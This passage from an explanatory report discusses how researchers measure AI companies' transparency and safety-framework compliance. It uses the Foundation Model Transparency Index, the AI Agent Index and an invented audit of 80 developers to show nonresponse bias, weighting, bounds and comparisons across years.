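For the six companies without their own reports, Wan and colleagues also tested whether an AI agent could do the searching. They built the agent on Anthropic's Claude 4 and gave it the same indicators as the human team, with the same restriction to official sources. It could run up to ten web searches per indicator and read PDF files. The researchers then compared its findings with the human team's.

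On average, the agent missed information that people had found for eight of the 100 indicators per company, and found additional information for 13. For five of the six companies, it found additional information on more indicators than it missed, and for Alibaba both counts were 16. A human search alone would therefore have made the companies that did not respond look less open than they were, although not every extra finding would have earned a point.

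The agent did best on how companies manage the use of their models, where it added information for 8.7 indicators per company and missed it for 2.7. It did worst on data and computing, where it added information for 0.5 and missed it for 2.8. Wan and colleagues think this is because information about training sits in a few technical documents that need close reading, while the rest is scattered over many pages. In a compliance study, an agent would probably be more useful for finding a safety framework than for judging whether the framework contains every required element. Newer models may narrow the gap between the two tasks.

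People still had to check everything the agent returned. The human team's mistakes were mostly omissions, but the agent also collected material that only looked relevant, and recognizing it often took expert knowledge. The length of the agent's output made checking harder. The researchers used the agent only to gather information and decided all the published scores themselves.

### The AI Agent Index

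The AI Agent Index had even less help from companies. Staufer and colleagues documented 30 agents, filling in 45 fields for each from public sources, and gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% responded at all, and only four of the 30 cases produced substantive comments. Staufer and colleagues attribute the previous edition's higher response rate to the academic groups it included.

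The researchers completed every entry before asking companies for corrections, so a company that didn't respond still appears in the index, but its entry wasn't checked by the people who know the product best. If most of the remaining mistakes are documents that the researchers missed, companies that didn't respond will look somewhat less open than they are. The team searched in English and Mandarin, so it may also have missed documents in other languages. A second annotator reviewed every entry and raised discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 fields, but reviewers can agree even when both have missed a document.

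The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that 198 of the 1,350 fields (15%) had no public information, while the paper gives 227 (17%). Both figures understate the share of safety information that is missing, because the fields include basic facts such as price and release date. Of the 240 safety fields, 135 (56%) were empty.

AI Agent Index's *Further Details* reports that developers had disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 most autonomous agents: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Many other developers rely on tests of the underlying model, which may not show what happens once it can use tools and act on websites.

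The 31% figure (four out of 13) is a share of agents, not developers, since OpenAI makes two of the four. It also measures disclosure rather than compliance, because the index did not check whether the companies had promised to publish these evaluations. With so few agents, each agent whose evaluation the search missed would raise the figure by nearly eight points.

### How silence biases the compliance share

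Suppose that the auditors of the invented sample of 80 developers cannot reach a verdict on a developer without its reply. For simplicity, assume again that every developer had the same chance of selection. Sixty developers reply and 36 of them comply, so the compliance share among those that reply is 60%. If four of the 20 that do not reply also comply, the true share for the sample is 40 out of 80, or 50%, as in the original audit.

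The bias from leaving out the silent developers has the same form as coverage bias. If $m$ is the fraction of the sample that is silent, $\theta_R$ the compliance share among developers that replied, $\theta_M$ the share among silent ones and $\theta$ the share for the whole sample, it is

$$\theta_R-\theta = m\,(\theta_R-\theta_M) = 0.25\times(60-20) = 10 \text{ points}.$$

Unlike with coverage bias, researchers know which developers did not respond and already have a web label for each, so they can follow up with them.

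The bias arises because 36 of the 40 compliant developers replied (90%) but only 24 of the 40 noncompliant ones did (60%). As with coverage bias, a larger audit would not remove it. If the researchers approached all 400 developers and got replies at the same rates, the estimate would still be 60%.

Without any assumption about the 20 silent developers, the compliance share for the sample lies between 45% (36 of 80, if none of them comply) and 70% (56 of 80, if all do). The 25-point gap equals the share of the sample that did not respond. These bounds describe only the 80 sampled developers, and allowing for sampling error would widen them to about 35% and 79% for the full list.

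Researchers who count every silent developer as non-compliant assume that none of them comply, and so present the lower bound as their estimate. Those who drop silent developers from the calculation assume that these developers comply as often as the ones that respond. Both assumptions are strong, and readers may not notice them.

### Comparing the remedies

The table shows four remedies applied to the same 80 developers. In this hypothetical example, reminders get responses from eight of the silent developers, two of which comply, and two out of ten comply in the random follow-up.

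| Remedy | Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds | 45% to 70% | Nothing about silent developers |
| Repeated contact | 56%, with bounds of 47.5% and 62.5% | For the 56%, that developers still silent comply as often as those that replied |
| Weighting by web label | 55.5% | Silent developers comply as often as those that replied with the same label |
| Intensive follow-up of a random ten | 50% | Auditors reach a verdict on all ten |

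Bounds alone can be enough to test a claim. In this sample, they rule out the claim that 80% of developers comply, but they don't show whether most do. Narrowing the bounds requires more replies, and the easiest way to get those is usually to ask again.

Reminders work best on developers that never meant to refuse, perhaps because the first email went to an address nobody reads. With eight more replies, 38 of the 68 developers that have replied comply, or 56%. That is still six points above the share for all developers, because only two of the 12 that remain silent comply. Only 25% of the late repliers comply, compared with 60% of the early ones, so it would be rash to assume that the last 12 comply at the average rate.

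Developers that never respond do not necessarily comply even less than those that respond late. Some companies stay silent because their lawyers are cautious or they dislike questionnaires. Anthropic did not write a report for the transparency index, yet it outscored four of the seven companies that did.

Weighting makes the developers that replied resemble the whole sample in characteristics researchers know for every developer, such as country, size or web label. The table below shows a hypothetical split of the replies by web label. In a real audit, the last column would be unknown.

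| Web label | Sampled | Replied | Comply, of those that replied | Comply, of those silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 48 | 40 | 33 (82.5%) | 3 of 8 |
| No | 32 | 20 | 3 (15%) | 1 of 12 |

Developers with negative labels replied less often, so they are underrepresented. Applying each group's rate to the whole group gives

$$\frac{48\times0.825+32\times0.15}{80} = 55.5\%.$$

This removes a little under half of the ten-point bias. Applying the same rates to the full list of 220 positive and 180 negative labels gives 52.1%, compared with 46.9% from the complete audit.

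The rest of the bias remains because noncompliant developers were also less likely to reply than compliant ones with the same label. Among developers with positive labels, 33 of the 36 compliant ones replied, but only seven of the 12 noncompliant ones did. Giving those 40 replies more weight leaves compliant developers overrepresented. Adjusting for more traits would help only if those traits explained why noncompliant developers reply less often. If a developer ignores the auditors because it has no framework to show them, its silence depends on compliance itself, and adjusting for its country and size will not remove the bias.

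Researchers can't detect this failure from the replies, because they would see the same 36 passes and 24 failures whether all 20 silent developers complied or none did.

Weighting the transparency index's scores by business model, for example, could be misleading. It would assume that the business-focused company that declined to take part would have scored about 68, the average for IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon, but the company's reason for declining suggests otherwise.

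Researchers can at least show how much the answer depends on the assumption. If compliant developers reply at rate $r_1$ and noncompliant ones at rate $r_0$, then

$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}=\frac{\theta_R}{1-\theta_R}\times\frac{r_0}{r_1}.$$

Among the developers that replied, 36 passed and 24 failed, which gives odds of 1.5. If compliant and noncompliant developers are equally likely to reply, the compliance share is 60%. If noncompliant developers are three-quarters as likely to reply, the share is 53%, and if they are two-thirds as likely, it is 50%. Nobody knows the right ratio in advance, but readers can see how large a difference in reply rates would change the conclusion.

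Intensive follow-up replaces the assumption with evidence. The researchers draw ten of the 20 silent developers at random and do whatever it takes to reach a verdict on each, such as telephoning its legal department, hiring someone who reads its language, or asking a regulator to write. If two of the ten comply, the estimated share for silent developers is 20%, and the estimate for the sample is

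$$0.75\times0.60+0.25\times0.20=50\%.$$

The auditors choose at random which silent developers to pursue, so the estimate is right on average even if silence depends entirely on compliance. Choosing the ten that look easiest to reach would lose this advantage, since they probably resemble those that have already replied.

Following up only half of the silent developers raises the standard error from 5.0 points for a complete audit to about 5.5, a small increase compared with the ten-point bias that the follow-up removes. At 16 hours per developer, the earlier assumption for an audit that includes requesting and checking evidence, auditing ten developers would take 160 hours and auditing all 20 would take 320.

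The method depends on the auditors reaching a verdict on nearly every developer they pursue. If they still couldn't reach one for two of the ten, each of those two would represent two of the 20 silent developers, and the researchers would have to report bounds again. If two of the other eight complied, the bounds would be 50% and 55%, compared with the original 45% and 70%.

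## Reporting the estimate and comparing years

The hypothetical study has produced several compliance shares, which describe different groups of developers and depend on different assumptions. Researchers should publish them together.

| Basis of the figure | Compliance share | Whom it describes | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web labels alone | 55% | The 400 listed developers | None, because every listed developer has a label |
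| Web labels corrected by the audit | 46.9% | The 400 listed developers | 39% to 55% |
| The same, if 10% of unlisted developers comply | 39.8% | All 495 developers | 34% to 46% |
| The same, if anywhere from none to all of them comply | No single figure | All 495 developers | 32% to 63% |

The corrected share for the list should be the main result, because the audit supports it directly. Researchers could round it to 47%, since the decimal place means little with a margin of nearly eight points. The 55% lets readers see how much the audit changed the result, but it is not a good estimate of compliance. Researchers should state the 10% assumption whenever they quote the 39.8%.

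A short summary of the invented result might read:

> On 30 June 2026, an estimated 47% of the 400 listed developers had published a safety framework that passed the test (95% confidence interval 39% to 55%). The list probably omits about 95 developers. The share for all developers could be between 32% and 63%, depending on how many of those 95 comply and on sampling error.

### Combining the errors

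The range of 32% to 63% takes the low end of the confidence interval and assumes that no unlisted developer complies, then takes the high end and assumes that they all do:

$$\frac{0.392\times400}{495}=32\%, \qquad \frac{0.545\times400+95}{495}=63\%.$$

This range is not a 95% confidence interval. If exactly 95 developers were unlisted, it would contain the true share in at least 97.5% of repeated samples, and in nearly all of them unless almost all or almost none of the unlisted developers complied. About 19 of the range's 31 percentage points come from the unlisted developers rather than from chance. The middle of the range is no more likely than the rest, because nothing in the calculation suggests that half of the unlisted developers comply.

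This range is calculated as if the estimate of 95 missing developers were exact. With 130 missing, the top of that estimate's 95% interval, the range widens to between 30% and 66%. With 176 missing, the figure that allows for famous firms, it widens to between 27% and 68%.

All these ranges also assume that the auditors reached a verdict on every developer in the sample. If 20 of the 80 developers in the example never replied, the share of listed developers that meet their commitments could be anywhere from 35% to 79%, and including the 95 unlisted developers widens the range to between 28% and 83%. A range that wide rules out very little, which is a good reason to pay for follow-up before publishing.

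### What a reader needs to know

Nobody can judge a compliance share without knowing how the researchers produced it. The table lists the minimum, filled in for the invented study.

| Item | Entry for the invented study |
|---|---|
| Population | Developers with a duty to publish a safety framework, each counted once |
| Date | Documents public on 30 June 2026, with saved copies |
| Test | Three yes-or-no questions, all of which need a yes |
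| List sources | 310 names on list A and 240 on list B, with 150 on both |
| Audit selection | Random draws of 48 from 220 positive web labels and 32 from 180 negative ones |
| Response rate | A verdict on all 80 audited developers |
| Label errors | 12 of the 48 positive labels and 4 of the 32 negative labels were wrong |
| Missing developers | About 95 (61 to 130), with results for none, 10% and all of them complying |

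Readers also need to know what a failure means. *Silent Updates* (2026), which scores AI providers on their public disclosures, links every score to documentary evidence and explains that a low score is not evidence of misconduct. A compliance study should call a failure a breach only if the developer is clearly in scope and the search was thorough.

Ties between researchers and the companies they score belong in the report too. Wan and colleagues disclose that one of them took a job at Google after they had finalized the scores, and that the Stanford centre behind their Foundation Model Transparency Index has partnerships with Google and IBM. They state that the partnerships did not affect the scoring, but readers will still want to know about them because IBM came first by 23 points.

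### Three years of the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The average score in the index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Some AI companies did become much more open and then less so, but the index also changed between editions, so the averages alone don't show how much openness changed.

In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves and scored ten companies. In 2024 they kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did. In 2025 they scored 13 companies, four of them for the first time, and wrote the reports for six of the 13. They also kept only nine indicators unchanged, added 55 new ones, and made the other 36 by modifying, splitting or merging old ones.

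Comparing the same companies each year removes one of these changes. Six companies appear in all three editions. Some of their earlier scores in the table are calculated from the score changes that Wan and colleagues report.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
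| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of these six | 35.8 | 53.8 | 43.0 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

Wan and colleagues describe the 2025 fall as a return to 2023 levels. Among these six companies, however, the average lost only about 11 of the 18 points it had gained. AI21 Labs accounted for nearly all of the remaining gain. The other five averaged 38.0 in 2023 and 38.4 in 2025, although Amazon rose 27 points and Meta fell 23.

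Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, and their average fell six points, from about 55 to 49, while the average for the whole index fell 17. The other 11 points come from the change in membership. The five companies that left the index had averaged about 63 in 2024, and the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by some of the index's researchers, mentions the new criteria and the new companies but still gives the fall as 58 to 40. A reader could easily take that as a measure of how much less transparent companies had become.

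The remaining six points could reflect tougher questions, less disclosure or both. Under the old index, a developer could earn credit for describing a model's capabilities with a term as broad as "text generation". The new index requires a list of the capabilities the developer specifically trained for, so a company could lose that point while disclosing as much as before. But IBM gained 31 points under the new questions and Writer gained 16, so higher scores were possible.

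Companies' answers to questions that appeared in both years are better evidence of a real retreat. In 2024 AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Neither company disclosed this information in 2025. Mistral lost its point for open weights because it replaced its downloadable flagship model with one that was not available for download outside the company. This was a real change in Mistral's business, but a study that tracked one model over time would have missed it.

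Small changes in score are not worth interpreting. In 2025, two researchers independently scored all 1,300 items and disagreed on 138, or nearly 11 per company, before settling their differences. Google's one-point gain since 2023 could easily have been a loss with different scorers.

### Auditing the same developers again

A compliance study has sampling error as well. Suppose researchers repeat the invented study a year later with an independent sample of 80 new audits and the same standard error of 3.9 points. The standard error of the change is then $\sqrt{3.9^2+3.9^2}$, or 5.5 points. They could not distinguish a rise or fall of less than about 11 points from chance.

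Auditing the same 80 developers again makes the comparison more precise, because most developers will probably get the same verdict both times. If $r$ is the correlation between the two years' verdicts among developers with the same web label, the standard error of the change is roughly

$$3.9\times\sqrt{2(1-r)}.$$

With a correlation of 0.7, this is 3.0 points, and a change of about six points would be detectable.

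A sample that never changes leaves out new developers. Developers in it also know they have been audited, and may tidy up their documents for that reason alone. A good compromise is to keep a random 40 of the original 80 and draw another 40 from the updated list. This design would detect a change of about nine percentage points. Comparing the two halves would also show whether a previous audit had affected compliance, but with 40 developers in each half, only a gap of more than about 20 percentage points would stand out.

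### Applying the new test to old documents

Researchers often need to change the test because the law has changed or the old questions have proved too easy. They can still compare years if they saved the earlier documents and apply the new test to them. Suppose 47% of listed developers passed last year's test, and 42% pass this year's, which adds a fourth question. If only 35% pass when researchers apply the new test to last year's documents, the share passing the same test has risen by seven points, although the reported share fell by five. The 35% is not a compliance share for the earlier year, since developers had no duty then to include the extra item.

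Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, used this approach to study what developers disclose about training. They applied 24 of the 2025 index's indicators to 41 old and new language models, or groups of models documented together, from 17 families. In 24 comparisons of consecutive releases, the score fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed the same seven times. Meta's original Llama met ten of the indicators, Llama 2 met six, and Llama 3.1 met eight.

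Unchanged scores sometimes hid changes in which indicators a model met. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, but OLMo 3 gained three indicators and lost three others. For example, it gave details of its computing hardware but no longer met the requirement to name the computing provider. A compliance share can hide similar changes among developers. If 30 developers on the invented list began to comply and 30 others stopped, the share would stay the same, but a regulator would want to know about the 30 that stopped. Researchers can estimate how many developers started and how many stopped by auditing some of the same developers twice.

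Islam and Zaman scored the documents available at the time of their study, not at each model's release, so a developer that had since deleted a report could look as if it had never published one. They used GPT-5.6 for the first round of scoring and then both checked every result, but the second checker could see the first one's work, so they could not measure how often two people would independently agree. They also scored models rather than developers, so a developer with several models can appear more than once.

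Rescoring works less well for answers to a questionnaire. If the transparency index's 2024 reports were rescored using the 2025 questions, companies would lose points for not answering questions they hadn't been asked.

### Changing the web-labelling model

Switching to a new language model can change the web labels even when no developer has changed anything. On the invented list, an estimated 55 of the 220 positive labels are wrong. If next year's model made half as many of these mistakes and the labels were otherwise the same, the share of positive labels would fall from 55% to about 48%, and someone who published only the web labels would report a seven-point drop.

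Researchers can avoid this by using the same model and instructions every year. They need a model they can store and run themselves, since a company may withdraw or alter one that it hosts. Or they can use the better model to label this year's documents and relabel last year's saved ones.

Each year's estimate needs its own random audit because even the same model's error rates can change with the documents. Reusing last year's eight-point correction would therefore be risky with the same model, and it would be a mistake with a new one. A new audit also allows researchers to switch models.

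### Developers that write to the test

Companies that know how researchers will score them can write their documents to fit the criteria. In 2025 the transparency index gave companies an example of a good answer to each question for the first time. Wan and colleagues found that almost every answer from IBM, the top scorer, followed the example's format. IBM's score therefore partly reflects how carefully it followed the instructions, but its disclosures also had substance. It was the only company to give outsiders enough detail to replicate its training data, and it put the cost of building one of its models at $10 million.

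Tailoring a disclosure to the scoring criteria is harmless if the criteria repeat what the law or promise requires, because a developer that supplies every required item has complied. It is a problem if scorers rely on something that only tends to accompany compliance. For example, if a language model usually passes documents with a section called "Risk thresholds", developers may learn to add the heading without naming a threshold. Researchers should publish the criteria so that developers know what they must disclose, but they have less reason to publish the exact instructions they give the model. Auditors who read the documents closely should also catch most of those that pass without complying.

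Changing the questions every year would make it harder for developers to prepare for them, but also harder to compare results across years. Keeping a fixed core of questions and reporting it separately from the rest would allow some comparison. The nine questions that remained in the transparency index are probably too few for this.

The index's creators would not regard all of this as a flaw. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months* (2024) describes the project as an attempt "to measure, and thereby improve, transparency", and Wan and colleagues call it a way to shape companies as well as study them. The 2024 edition did well by that standard, with companies releasing new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Several disclosed for the first time how much computation or what hardware they had used in training, and some set up internal procedures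 for preparing their reports. New information earned AI21 Labs, Writer and the German developer Aleph Alpha roughly half of their points.

This is a good reason to think the 2024 rise was more than an artefact of the new method, since the public learned things it had not known before. But the rise cannot show what companies would have disclosed if nobody had asked, and it is not evidence about developers that the researchers never contacted. An audit of 80 developers could likewise persuade many of them to publish their frameworks while leaving the other 320 unchanged. If researchers then audited only the same 80 the following year, they would attribute the improvement to all 400 developers when it had occurred only among those 80.

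Disclosures that companies make on request may not last. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the researchers contacted submitted reports, but in 2025 only seven of 23 did. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions for the 2024 edition, but left out all three the next year.
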